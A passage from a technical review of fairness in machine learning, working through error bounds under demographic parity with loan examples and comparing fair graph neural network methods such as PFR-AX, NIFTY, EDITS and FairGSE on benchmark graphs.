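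They suggest that the correction works well partly because it adds information about neighbours. Once trained, however, $g$ uses only the node's own features, so $\tilde x_i$ cannot contain any information about a particular node that $x_i$ did not. The correction may not remove any information either. If different values of $x_i$ always give different values of $\tilde x_i$, a sufficiently flexible probe can recover the group as well as before.

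Yang and colleagues measured separability by training a predictor of the protected attribute on the features before and after the correction. The attribute was much harder to predict from the corrected features, and one round of message passing made it easier to predict from both versions. But they used a linear predictor and applied it to the features, not to the GNN's final embeddings. A linear predictor fails when the group means coincide, so the test may have missed differences in spread or shape.

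## How much accuracy must be given up?

In the tests described so far, hiding group membership sometimes barely reduced accuracy and sometimes made the model nearly useless. Part of this loss depends on the method, but no method can avoid a theoretical minimum error, which depends on how much the groups' base rates differ.

### The minimum error under equal approval rates

Suppose 60% of a lender's male applicants and 30% of its female applicants would repay a loan. If the lender approves the same share of both groups, it will make mistakes even if it knows exactly who would repay. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on the rate of these mistakes.

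For each group $s$, let $\pi_s$ be the base rate, $q_s$ the share of people the lender approves and $e_s$ the error rate. The number of approvals can differ from the number of good risks only through mistakes, so $|\pi_s-q_s|\le e_s$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$|\pi_0-\pi_1|\ \le\ |\pi_0-q_0|+|q_0-q_1|+|q_1-\pi_1|\ \le\ e_0+\Delta_{DP}+e_1$$

Under demographic parity $\Delta_{DP}=0$, and therefore

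$$e_0+e_1\ \ge\ |\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

It follows that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap.

In the example, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.30. An ideal encoder reaches this minimum. It has access to everyone's group and to a perfect ranking of each group's members by how likely they are to repay. It assigns a 1 to the top 45% of each group and a 0 to everyone else, and the lender approves everyone with a 1.

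| Per 100 applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved | 45 | 45 |
| Good risks refused | 15 | 0 |
| Bad risks approved | 0 | 15 |
| Error rate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 1 |

Any common approval rate between 30% and 60% gives the same total of 0.30, and a rate of 45% divides it equally between the two groups. The overall error rate also depends on the sizes of the groups. If 90% of the applicants are men, approving 60% of each group gives an overall error rate of only 3%, but all the mistakes are loans to women who will not repay. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a minority group.

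Equal approval rates again leave an equal opportunity gap: all creditworthy women get a loan, but a quarter of the creditworthy men do not.

### Approximately matched groups

Since the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings limits the parity gap, the same argument covers embeddings that still reveal some group information:

$$e_0+e_1\ \ge\ |\pi_0-\pi_1|-TV$$

If the encoder assigns a 1 to the most likely 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the total variation is 0.10 and each group has an error rate of 0.10. These error rates sum to 0.20, which is again the minimum. Once the total variation reaches 0.30, the minimum is zero, because the encoder can then output the true outcome.

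The inequality can also show that a probe is weak. Suppose a developer reports an error rate of 0.05 in each group and a probe that does no better than chance. The total variation must be at least 0.20, so some other probe would reach a balanced accuracy of at least 0.60.

Zhao and Gordon prove a similar but much weaker bound using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the quantity that an ideal adversary measures. If the groups in the example are perfectly matched, this bound only requires the error rates to add up to at least about 0.03.

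### Uncertain outcomes make parity cheaper

The bound concerns the total number of mistakes, not the number that fairness adds. Real lenders cannot predict repayment perfectly, and their existing mistakes may already exceed the minimum. Keep the base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, but suppose the lender knows only each applicant's chance of repaying:

| Men | Chance of repaying | Women | Chance of repaying |
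|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 60% | 0.1 |

A lender who approves everyone with a chance of repaying above one half approves 60% of the men and 20% of the women. The error rates are 0.24 and 0.18, which already add up to more than 0.30. Approving the 40% of each group most likely to repay closes the parity gap and raises the error rates to 0.28 and 0.22. Parity therefore lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points in each group, compared with 15 when the lender knew the outcomes. Only the decisions about people with a 0.6 or 0.4 chance of repaying change, and the lender was already often wrong about them.

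Zhao and Gordon found a similar pattern when they trained a neural network on the Adult census data to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a gap of 19.7 percentage points.

| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9% |
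| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8% |

An adversary weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Increasing the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. The sum of the errors was above the 19.7% bound even without an adversary, so the bound does not explain the extra errors. They depend on how well the training works and on how many uncertain cases lie near the cut-off.

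The bound is also consistent with the small accuracy losses reported for many graph methods, such as FairProp. On the Pokec graphs in Kariotakis and Konar's tests, the unmodified model was wrong about roughly a third of the users. If its error rate was similar in both groups, the sum of the two rates was about 0.65, and the bound would have required more errors only if the base-rate gap was larger than that. In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026), two of the three models with the smallest parity gaps lost between 2% and 3% in accuracy.

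### Matching the groups overall and within each outcome

The 45% rule treats men and women equally overall, but not among people who would repay. A developer might therefore want embeddings that satisfy both independence and separation. Independence requires the embeddings to have the same distribution in both groups. Separation requires the same distribution in both groups among people with a positive outcome, and also among people with a negative one. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, May 2026) proves that when base rates differ between the groups, embeddings that satisfy both conditions contain no information about the outcome.

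The proof takes one line. Each group's distribution is a mixture of the distributions for its good and bad risks, weighted by the base rate. If separation holds, both groups mix the same two distributions, and subtracting one mixture from the other gives

$$p(z\mid s=0)-p(z\mid s=1)=(\pi_0-\pi_1)\big(p(z\mid y=1)-p(z\mid y=0)\big)$$

Independence makes the left side zero. Since the base rates differ, good and bad risks must have the same distribution of embeddings, and no model can tell them apart. The previous section applied the same equation to averages, where it limited linear removal. Here it applies to whole distributions, so a nonlinear model cannot avoid this limit.

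Embeddings that satisfy the conditions only approximately can keep some signal. Let $\varepsilon$ be the violation of independence, $\rho$ the larger violation of separation across the two outcomes, and $\omega_s$ the difference between good and bad risks within group $s$. Smola and Smola measure all three by maximum mean discrepancy and prove that

$$\omega_s\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{|\pi_0-\pi_1|}$$

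For a yes-or-no decision, these quantities are familiar rates, up to a common constant. The parity gap is $\varepsilon$, the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates is $\rho$, and the signal is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The formula can be checked on three rules for the lender who knows who would repay:

| Rule | Approved: men, women | $\varepsilon$ | $\rho$ | Signal: men, women | Limit on signal |
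|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all good risks | 60%, 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Approve the likeliest 45% | 45%, 45% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Refuse a random half of applicants, approve the good risks among the rest | 30%, 15% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the 45% rule, the true positive rates differ by 0.25 and the false positive rates by 0.21 (0 for men and 15 out of 70 for women). The signal is slightly below the limit because the formula applies the larger gap to both outcomes.

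The other two rules reach the limit exactly, and the third shows how to do so in general. A developer can start with a rule that satisfies separation and give a random fraction of people the same output. This reduces the parity gap and the signal by the same factor and keeps the error rates equal across groups. By choosing the fraction, the developer can reach any point on the line between no signal and the most that separation allows. Getting more signal than that requires violating separation to some degree, and the best possible trade-off then falls below the line.

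The random rule reaches the limit but is unattractive, because it refuses half of the creditworthy applicants by lottery. If the two groups are equally large, it is wrong about 22.5% of applicants, compared with 15% for the 45% rule. Smola and Smola prove that 22.5% is the lowest possible overall error for a parity gap of 0.15 when error rates are equal across groups. Closing the gap completely while keeping those rates equal would raise the error to 45%, the same as refusing everyone. The formula also weights the parity gap and the difference in error rates equally, but a lender may care much more about one than the other.

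When the outcomes are uncertain, Smola and Smola compute the best trade-off in three steps:

1. Estimate each person's chance of a positive outcome, using a model that did not train on that person.
2. In each group, approve people whose estimate is above a cut-off drawn at random from a list. The approval and error rates then depend linearly on the probability of drawing each cut-off.
3. Choose the probabilities that give the most signal while keeping $\varepsilon+\rho$ within a budget. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

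The lender needs to know each applicant's group to apply the resulting rule.

### Tests on census and court data

Smola and Smola tested this on three tabular datasets. The base-rate gap was 0.199 between men and women in Adult, 0.132 between Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and 0.086 between white and non-white Californians in ACS, which contains census data on income.

Three kinds of fair encoder, including one trained against an adversary, stayed below the limit, most of them well below it. They could not have exceeded it, because the inequality holds by algebra for any set of records. The shortfall means that the classifiers built on these features had less signal than their level of unfairness allowed. When Smola and Smola instead applied their linear program to scores computed from the encoders' features on Adult, it kept 93% to 98% of the signal it had on the original data. Most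 of the useful information was therefore still in the features. But the program also uses each person's group, so this result doesn't show that the encoders had hidden group membership.

They also checked whether the rules from the linear program stayed close to the limit on new records. At the point with the most signal under exact separation, unfairness was above the minimum by 9% on Adult, 0.5% on ACS and 87% on COMPAS. Another way of averaging over the ten random splits gave larger excesses of 17%, 10% and 160%. COMPAS has only 5,278 records, and the uncertainty was too large to tell whether its rule was close to the limit.

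On Adult, the best cut-off for each group gave a signal of 0.63 in one group and 0.73 in the other. Exact separation, which requires equal error rates in both groups, lowered the second group's signal to 0.63 and left the first unchanged. In all 30 combinations of dataset and split, the group that was harder to predict kept its signal, and the other group's signal fell to the same level.

The theorem in the paper's title is that any two groups with different distributions can pass any finite list of fairness tests that compare averages and still fail a test that is not on the list. This is another reason not to rely on a few probes.

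### Matching only within each outcome

One way to avoid the minimum error is to require separation instead of independence. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train two adversaries, one on people with a positive outcome and one on people with a negative outcome. Their method, CFAIR, also weights both outcomes equally in the task loss, even if one is rare.

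If the groups match perfectly within each outcome, every classifier on the embeddings has the same true and false positive rates in both groups. Its parity gap is then the base-rate gap times the difference between these two rates, as in the earlier discussion of PFR on the Crime data. Meeting CFAIR's goal therefore cannot produce a parity gap larger than the base-rate gap, which is the gap that perfect predictions would have. In the example, the goal allows the lender to approve exactly the good risks, with no errors and a parity gap of 0.30. With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the parity gap would be 0.21, and the error rates would be 0.16 for men and 0.13 for women.

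The groups remain partly separable because the outcome is related to gender. If the embeddings fully reveal the outcome, the best probe in the example has a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

Zhao and colleagues tested CFAIR on Adult and COMPAS. On Adult, the groups' error rates differed by about 12 points with all the other methods, and CFAIR reduced this gap almost to zero at its highest adversary weight. But it also greatly increased the total error, because it gives both outcomes equal weight and only about a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income. On COMPAS, where 47% of defendants re-offended, CFAIR lost less accuracy than the other fair methods.

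### New populations and new tasks

A bank may want to publish one set of embeddings that others can use for any purpose without treating the groups unfairly. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is impossible in two ways.

First, parity can fail when the population changes. Suppose the lender uses the encoder from the 45% rule at a new branch. The female applicants are similar to before, but most of the male applicants have secure jobs, and 80% of the men have a 1. Approving everyone with a 1 now gives a parity gap of 35 points. Unless the embeddings are the same for everyone, some population will produce a parity gap. Lechner and colleagues use the example of a branch with a different ratio of men to women, but changing that ratio alone would not affect parity, because the mix of people within at least one group has to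 change.

The other problem arises with a second task in the same population. Suppose another company wants to predict who will move house within a year. Half of the men and half of the women will move, and moving is unrelated to repayment. If the embeddings allow perfect predictions of both outcomes, someone can also use the repayment classifier to choose among people who will move. It selects 60% of these men and 30% of these women, which violates equalized odds for the second task. Lechner and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable if at least one task has unequal base rates. Their theorem needs an exception for exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default, because one bit is enough to predict both without conflict.

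Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, give a more optimistic result for a fixed population and tasks unknown in advance. If the groups are hard to separate and the embeddings predict a task well, every classifier for that task is approximately fair by seven measures, including parity and equal opportunity. The worst cases occur in tasks that the embeddings predict badly, and Shen and colleagues argue that few people would use such predictions. This argument assumes that users want accurate predictions. Lechner and colleagues' result also covers a user who wants to discriminate and can pick any classifier.

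Shen and colleagues' guarantee also involves a trade-off when base rates differ. In the example with two equally large groups and perfectly matched embeddings, their formula allows a balanced accuracy of up to 95% in predicting repayment. Zhao and Gordon's bound implies a stricter limit of 86%.

### When hiding the group can be free

If the base rates are equal, the minimum error is zero. Suppose 45% of both men and women would repay, but men ask for larger loans for reasons unrelated to repayment. An encoder can subtract this difference without losing any information about who will repay. Accuracy can even improve if the same loan amount indicates a different chance of repayment for men and women, much as PFR's AUC rose on the synthetic admissions data. Removing group differences that are irrelevant to the task may also stop a model from learning chance patterns in a small training set.

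Equal base rates do not guarantee that a particular method costs nothing, since it may still remove useful information along with the group.

Biased labels are another exception. Suppose 60% of both women and men would repay a loan, but the records wrongly list a random half of the women who would repay as defaulters. The recorded repayment rate for women is then 30%. A lender who approves exactly the applicants who would repay approves 60% of each group and makes no mistakes. Measured against the records, however, the lender's error rate for women is 30%, so a developer would wrongly conclude that much accuracy had been lost.

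*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) argues that a fairness constraint may improve accuracy on the true population when the training data misrepresent one group, either in who they include or in how they label people. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) likewise treats the recorded labels as a distorted version of unknown true ones. But we cannot tell from the records alone whether they are distorted. If only 30% of women would in fact repay, approving 60% of them leads to real defaults.

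### What changes on a graph

The minimum error applies even though nodes in a graph are not independent. The proof only involves counting people and mistakes, so the minimum holds exactly for the nodes of one fixed graph, and Kariotakis and Konar define the parity gap over such a set of nodes. The developer has to take the base rates from the same nodes as the errors. If the test nodes have base rates of 0.55 and 0.35, the minimum is 0.20, whatever the base rates in the whole graph.

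Dependence between connected people makes it harder to draw conclusions about new people from test results. In the German credit graph, edges join similar clients, so a model that misjudges one client will probably misjudge the neighbours too. A test on 100 clients therefore provides less evidence than a test on 100 independent people, and standard confidence intervals for the errors and the parity gap will tend to be too narrow. New clients also change the embeddings of their neighbours, so groups whose embeddings matched during testing can become easier to separate as the graph grows, even if the original clients' features stay the same.

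The bound also does not account for edges. When base rates are equal across groups, the minimum error is zero, but a method that cuts edges within groups can still lose accuracy.

For link prediction, the bound applies to pairs of nodes. The two groups are same-gender and different-gender pairs, and the base rate is the share of pairs that have an edge. In a large sparse graph, both base rates are close to zero, so the minimum error is tiny. But researchers usually test on the existing edges and a sample of unconnected pairs, which raises both base rates. If the two genders are equally common, homophily is 0.80 and the test set has as many unconnected pairs as edges, about 62% of same-gender pairs and 29% of different-gender pairs in the test set have an edge. Equal average predictions for both kinds of pair would then require mean absolute errors that add up to at least 0.33, mostly because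 of how the researchers chose the test pairs.

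## What have comparative tests found, and how reliable are they?

Comparisons between methods also depend on the test data, the training settings and the rule for choosing which result to report. Merchant and Castillo ran the main comparison that includes PFR-AX, their method for correcting both features and edges. They found that no method gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on every graph.

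### Four graphs and three networks

Merchant and Castillo used four graphs. The protected attribute was gender in the German credit graph and Penn94, age in a graph of credit card clients, and region in Pokec-z. On each graph, they trained a GCN and two other GNNs, GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own vector separate from the summary of its neighbours, and GIN, which adds up the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. They trained on 60% of the nodes and tested on 20%, except on Penn94, where those shares were reversed. Each result is an average over five runs.

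One study compared PFR-AX and its variants with four other approaches. The simplest deletes the protected column from the features. EDITS changes the features and edges before training. NIFTY, Agarwal and colleagues' method, trains a GNN to give a person a similar embedding when the recorded gender changes. PostProcess leaves the model unchanged and switches a random share of the protected group's refusals to approvals.

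The table gives the AUC for the prediction task, followed by the demographic parity gap in percentage points. The last column shows the stronger of two versions of PostProcess.

| Graph, GNN | Unmodified | Column deleted | PFR-X | PFR-AX | NIFTY | PostProcess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, GCN | 0.687, 5.16 | 0.688, 2.88 | 0.698, 4.20 | 0.638, 3.88 | 0.658, 2.18 | 0.670, 1.08 |
| German, GraphSAGE | 0.688, 4.45 | 0.685, 5.03 | 0.708, 3.07 | 0.708, 2.76 | 0.653, 3.98 | 0.680, 0.97 |
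| German, GIN | 0.709, 8.60 | 0.707, 1.50 | 0.619, 1.22 | 0.590, 2.60 | 0.654, 2.12 | 0.680, 2.88 |
| Credit cards, GCN | 0.720, 2.52 | 0.681, 6.19 | 0.735, 0.32 | 0.727, 1.34 | 0.715, 3.61 | 0.713, 1.40 |
| Credit cards, GraphSAGE | 0.737, 4.48 | 0.739, 3.88 | 0.751, 2.75 | 0.747, 2.67 | 0.726, 4.11 | 0.725, 0.22 |
| Credit cards, GIN | 0.739, 2.02 | 0.713, 0.69 | 0.742, 0.61 | 0.716, 1.62 | 0.716, 3.27 | 0.735, 0.19 |
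| Penn94, GCN | 0.761, 1.86 | 0.765, 1.81 | 0.796, 1.21 | 0.734, 1.44 | 0.771, 1.01 | 0.758, 2.82 |
| Penn94, GraphSAGE | 0.838, 3.76 | 0.841, 3.91 | 0.830, 4.33 | 0.807, 4.73 | 0.782, 2.00 | 0.832, 5.15 |
| Penn94, GIN | 0.789, 1.55 | 0.778, 1.06 | 0.694, 1.67 | 0.731, 1.18 | 0.769, 0.86 | 0.784, 3.12 |
| Pokec-z, GCN | 0.701, 0.53 | 0.701, 0.38 | 0.616, 0.22 | 0.615, 0.50 | 0.627, 0.70 | 0.700, 0.58 |
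| Pokec-z, GraphSAGE | 0.828, 0.86 | 0.830, 0.38 | 0.775, 0.33 | 0.778, 0.33 | 0.806, 0.37 | 0.827, 1.01 |
| Pokec-z, GIN | 0.712, 0.41 | 0.710, 0.14 | 0.623, 0.18 | 0.641, 0.67 | 0.669, 0.16 | 0.712, 0.46 |

The published Pokec-z rows are missing one value, presumably the one for EDITS, which ran out of memory on this graph. The Pokec-z figures for the PFR variants depend on this assumption.

PFR-AX narrowed the parity gap in ten of the twelve combinations but lowered the AUC in nine. Its best result was on the German graph with GraphSAGE, where the AUC rose from 0.688 to 0.708 and the gap fell from 4.45 to 2.76 points. With GIN on the same graph, the gap fell from 8.60 to 2.60 points, but the AUC dropped from 0.709 to 0.590. On Pokec-z with a GCN, PFR-AX lowered the AUC from 0.701 to 0.615 and left the gap almost unchanged.

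PFR-X, which corrects only the features, did better on the credit card graph, where it raised the AUC and narrowed the gap with all three GNNs. Perhaps it removed age differences that had little to do with repayment, similar to what PFR did in the synthetic admissions data. On Pokec-z, however, PFR-X lowered the AUC by 5 to 9 points.

PFR-AX also widened the equal opportunity gap in eight of the twelve combinations, including all three on the German graph. This is consistent with the theory, since making groups less separable limits the parity gap but not the equal opportunity gap.

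On the credit card graph, Merchant and Castillo also plotted the models' scores. For protected clients who would pay, PFR-AX moved the scores further above the cut-off, while NIFTY moved them closer to it. These scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a higher score does not mean the model's confidence is justified.

### Claims that the appendix does not support

Merchant and Castillo write that, on the German graph, PFR-AX narrowed the parity gap by up to 70% with an accuracy loss of less than 5%, and post-processing narrowed it by up to 80% with a loss of less than 1%. The results in their appendix support neither claim. PFR-AX achieved a 70% reduction only with GIN, where AUC fell by 17%. It kept the loss below 5% only with GraphSAGE, where the gap narrowed by 38%.

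Post-processing narrowed the gap by up to 79%, and in that case it lowered the AUC by 2.5%. Where it lowered the AUC by less than 1%, it narrowed the gap by at most 37%. In the appendix, the AUC rose with EDITS in five of nine combinations and never fell by more than 0.034, although the text also describes EDITS as causing large losses in accuracy.

### Deleting the column

Many earlier studies did not test the simplest intervention, deleting the protected column. Merchant and Castillo found it competitive. Deletion narrowed the parity gap in nine of the twelve combinations, and the AUC changed by at most 0.011 except on the credit card graph. Deletion did better than PFR-AX on both AUC and parity gap in six combinations, and PFR-AX did better on both in three.

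However, deleting the column does not reliably narrow the gap. With a GCN on the credit card graph, it widened the gap from 2.52 to 6.19 points and lowered the AUC from 0.720 to 0.681. A model can still infer a client's age group from other features and the edges, but it can no longer use the column to correct for differences between age groups. Chance or tuning may also explain part of the change.

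### Changing the decisions afterwards

PostProcess never turns an approval into a refusal. The lender in the first section approved 75 of 100 men and 55 of 100 women, so to close the parity gap it must approve 20 of the 45 refused women. Of these women, 12 are good risks and 33 are bad ones, so choosing 20 at random adds about 5 good risks and 15 bad ones. Mistakes among the women rise from 19 to about 28.

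Approving the refused women with the highest scores would usually be better than choosing at random. With a perfect ranking, the 20 new approvals would include all 12 good risks, and mistakes would fall to 15. Merchant and Castillo tested only the random version, so their results probably understate what post-processing can achieve.

Even so, the stronger version narrowed the parity gap on both credit graphs with all three GNNs and lowered the AUC by at most 0.029. It also takes almost no time to run. But on Penn94 and Pokec-z, it widened the gap with all three GNNs. Extra approvals for the protected group can close a gap only if that group has the lower approval rate, and too many create a gap in the other direction.

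Another drawback of post-processing is that the decision depends directly on a person's group, which Merchant and Castillo define as direct discrimination. The lender also needs everyone's group label when making decisions. PFR-AX needs the labels to prepare the data, but it does not use a separate decision rule for each group.

### A benchmark of ten methods

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* compares ten methods on seven graphs but does not include PFR. Seven of the methods aim for group fairness and three for individual fairness. Two of the graphs are new co-author networks, where the protected attribute is the continent of an author's employer and the task is to predict the author's field of research. The researchers chose the settings that gave each method the lowest loss on validation nodes and averaged the results of three runs.

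No method was best overall in this comparison either. Fairwalk had the smallest parity gap on four graphs, and CrossWalk, EDITS and FairEdit (which edits edges) each had the smallest gap on one. The method with the smallest gap on a graph never had the highest AUC on that graph. EDITS and FairEdit ran out of memory on four of the seven graphs.

Some of the small gaps came from models that predicted poorly. On the German graph, CrossWalk had a parity gap of 0.35 points, but its AUC was 0.51, barely above chance, while a GCN's was 0.67. Scores that are almost unrelated to credit risk may be almost unrelated to gender too.

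Some of the reported standard deviations are also too large for their averages. On the German graph, EDITS had an average gap of 0.18 points with a standard deviation of 1.78. Gaps are absolute values, and three non-negative numbers that average 0.18 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.31. The smallest gaps on Pokec-z and Pokec-n have the same problem. The researchers may have averaged signed differences, which can cancel out. For example, differences of +2.0, −1.6 and +0.1 points average less than 0.2, although their average size is about 1.2. If so, the smallest gaps in the benchmark are much too low.

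### PFR in the GraphGini tests

In *GRAPHGINI*, Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used PFR as a baseline for their method, which aims at both individual and group fairness. They fed the PFR vectors into three GNNs: GCN, GIN and JK, which combines the vectors from all its layers. They measured individual unfairness by the total squared distance between the embeddings of similar nodes, and group disparity by the ratio between the two groups' values, ideally 1.

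| Graph | GNN | AUC, unmodified → PFR | Group disparity, unmodified → PFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | GCN | 0.68 → 0.64 | 1.32 → 1.41 |
| Credit cards | GIN | 0.71 → 0.71 | 1.75 → 2.40 |
| Credit cards | JK | 0.64 → 0.67 | 1.32 → 1.35 |
| Income | GCN | 0.77 → 0.75 | 1.29 → 1.32 |
| Income | GIN | 0.81 → 0.79 | 1.87 → 2.36 |
| Income | JK | 0.80 → 0.73 | 1.18 → 1.12 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 0.77 → 0.53 | 6.90 → 15.84 |
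| Pokec-n | GIN | 0.76 → 0.60 | 8.35 → 6.20 |
| Pokec-n | JK | 0.79 → 0.68 | 8.47 → 15.66 |

PFR increased group disparity in seven of the nine cases. On Pokec-n with a GCN, it reduced individual unfairness by about 90%, but the AUC fell almost to chance. A model that gave everyone the same embedding would have no individual unfairness, so PFR may have achieved this reduction by destroying information.

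These results are weak evidence about separability. Group disparity compares how consistently a model treats similar people within each group. A model can be equally consistent for two groups whose embeddings are completely different. Sirohi and colleagues also do not report the fairness weight, the number of dimensions or the ranking they used for PFR, and PFR is sensitive to all three.

### Small gaps from approving nearly everyone

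A lender who approves every applicant has a parity gap and an equal opportunity gap of zero. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *FairGSE* that several recent methods come close to approving everyone. They tested seven fairness methods on the credit card graph, where 78% of clients have the positive label, and measured the false positive rate, which is the share of clients with the negative label whom the model classifies as positive.

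| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GCN | 75.7% | 14.6 | 46.0% |
| EDITS | 73.4% | 11.5 | 42.7% |
| FairVGNN | 70.8% | 3.1 | 90.7% |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0% | 1.6 | 78.4% |
| FairGP | 78.0% | 0.7 | 84.7% |
| FairSIN | 77.9% | 0.5 | 99.8% |
| FairGSE | 75.1% | 5.1 | 41.5% |

FairSIN has the same accuracy a lender would get by approving everyone. Its AUC of 0.72 does not reveal this, because a model can rank clients reasonably well and still place nearly all of them above the cut-off. The introduction to *FairGSE* describes FairSIN as classifying nearly everyone as a defaulter, but 78% of the labels are positive, so a positive prediction must mean that the client will pay.

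The same may have happened in other tests. In Kariotakis and Konar's experiments, FairSAD had an accuracy of 78.1% and a parity gap of 0.4 points on the credit card data, close to what approving everyone would give. Merchant and Castillo do not report approval rates, but they say their models refused few protected clients on this graph. Some of the small gaps in their results may therefore come from approving nearly everyone.

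*FairGSE* reweights the graph's edges so that they connect the groups more evenly and nodes have similar total edge weights. A second loss term keeps the embeddings close to those from the original graph. On the credit card graph, FairGSE narrowed the gap from 14.6 to 5.1 points without increasing false positives. The headline claim of a 39% reduction in false positives comes from comparing it with FairVGNN on the Pokec-n graph. FairGP's false positive rate on that graph was 19.0%, almost the same as FairGSE's 18.5%.

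Ye and colleagues also present a theorem that cannot hold as stated. It sets an upper limit on the false positive rate of any classifier trained on the embeddings, based only on the edges, the groups and the share of negative labels. For a graph with the best possible edge weights and 22% negative labels, the limit would be 18%, but a classifier that approves everyone has a false positive rate of 100% on any graph.

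### Fairer links in the wrong places

The parity gap can also mislead in link prediction, where it compares predicted links within groups with those between groups. A model can close this gap by suggesting more links between groups where they already mix, while people in a segregated part of the network get no new connections. *k-hop Fairness* (Marey, Viard and Laclau, 2026) therefore measures fairness separately for each distance between nodes.

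For each person, they look at everyone exactly $k$ steps away and average the predicted link probabilities, counting people outside group $s$ as zero. Averaging over the members of group $s_1$ gives $\phi^{(k)}_{s_1\to s}$, the group's exposure to group $s$. The fairness gap at distance $k$ is

$$NF^{(k)}=\max_{s}\ \max_{s_1\neq s_2}\big|\phi^{(k)}_{s_1\to s}-\phi^{(k)}_{s_2\to s}\big|$$

A value near zero at $k=2$ means the groups have similar exposure among friends of friends, but the gap at $k=3$ may still be large. Marey and colleagues report that their post-processing method gave better trade-offs than existing fair link predictors, but they judged the trade-offs by their own measure, which the other methods were not designed to improve.

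### Does the graph help at all?

Edges based on feature similarity mostly repeat what the features already contain. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* by comparing GNNs with an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges. The table gives the AUC and the parity gap in percentage points.

| Graph | Features only | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
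|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.72, 7.3 | 0.74, 36.7 | 0.62, 1.8 | 0.69, 4.8 |
| Defendants on bail | 0.91, 0.8 | 0.89, 7.4 | 0.89, 7.3 | 0.81, 5.0 |
| Credit cards | 0.71, 2.3 | 0.68, 11.5 | 0.69, 4.4 | 0.69, 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 0.71, 2.8 | 0.75, 4.8 | 0.71, 2.4 | 0.70, 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 0.72, 6.6 | 0.75, 7.8 | 0.70, 5.8 | 0.69, 5.7 |
| Basketball players | 0.72, 4.0 | 0.77, 2.0 | 0.76, 1.9 | 0.69, 6.2 |

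Researchers built the edges of the first three graphs from feature similarity. On the bail graph, the neural network that didn't use edges had both the highest AUC and the smallest gap, so a developer could do better by ignoring the graph than by correcting it. On the German graph, edges are only weakly related to credit risk. In Merchant and Castillo's version, 60% of edges join clients with the same label, but random edges would do so 58% of the time because 70% of clients are good risks.

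On the credit card data, the features-only network probably looked fairer than the GCN only because it approved everyone in most runs. Its gap averaged 2.3 points (standard deviation 4.5) and its accuracy averaged 76.9% (standard deviation 1.9). These figures fit five runs in which the network approved everyone four times, giving a gap of zero and an accuracy of 77.9%. In the fifth run, the gap would have been about 11 points, similar to the GCN's.

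On the three social networks, the GCN's AUC was 3 to 4 points higher than that of the features-only network, so Qian and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the edges of all six graphs lack meaningful information. However, FairGNN lost this advantage on both Pokec graphs. On Pokec-z, its AUC and parity gap were almost the same as those of the features-only network. A features-only baseline would therefore help interpret the Pokec-z results for PFR-AX, but Merchant and Castillo did not include one.

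### New test graphs

Qian and colleagues also built synthetic graphs whose edges help prediction but add bias. The probability of an edge between two nodes depends on both nodes' groups and labels. On one of these graphs, a GCN raised the AUC from the features-only network's 0.79 to 0.87, but the parity gap grew from 10.5 to 22.0 points. FairGNN narrowed the gap to 1.2 points with an AUC of 0.83, while NIFTY widened it to 31.9 points. A method's ranking can therefore be very different on a graph whose edges help prediction.

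They also modified the three credit and bail graphs. On the German graph, they removed edges between people with different labels and added edges between people with the same label, which raised the GCN's AUC from 0.74 to 0.87. On the credit card graph, they only removed edges between people with different labels. On the bail graph, they replaced some edges between the groups with edges between people who share both a group and a label. All these changes depend on the true labels, which would include those of the test nodes, but a real lender does not know future repayments when building a graph.

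Another new graph connects basketball and baseball players who follow each other on Twitter. The task is to predict the sport, and race is the protected attribute. The base rates in the two groups are 92% and 7%, so even perfect predictions have a parity gap of about 86 points. By the bound in the previous section, closing that gap would require error rates that add up to at least 0.86. The GCN's parity gap was 81 points, but its equal opportunity gap was only 3.5 points, so the parity gap alone is weak evidence of unfair treatment here.

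### One model, very different starting points

To compare interventions, researchers first need to know how unfair an unmodified model is, and their estimates differ greatly. The table gives the parity gap, in percentage points, of a GCN with no fairness intervention.

| Study | German credit | Credit cards | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant and Castillo | 5.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Qian and colleagues | 36.7 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
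| *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* | 32.4 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | not tested | 14.6 | 2.3 |

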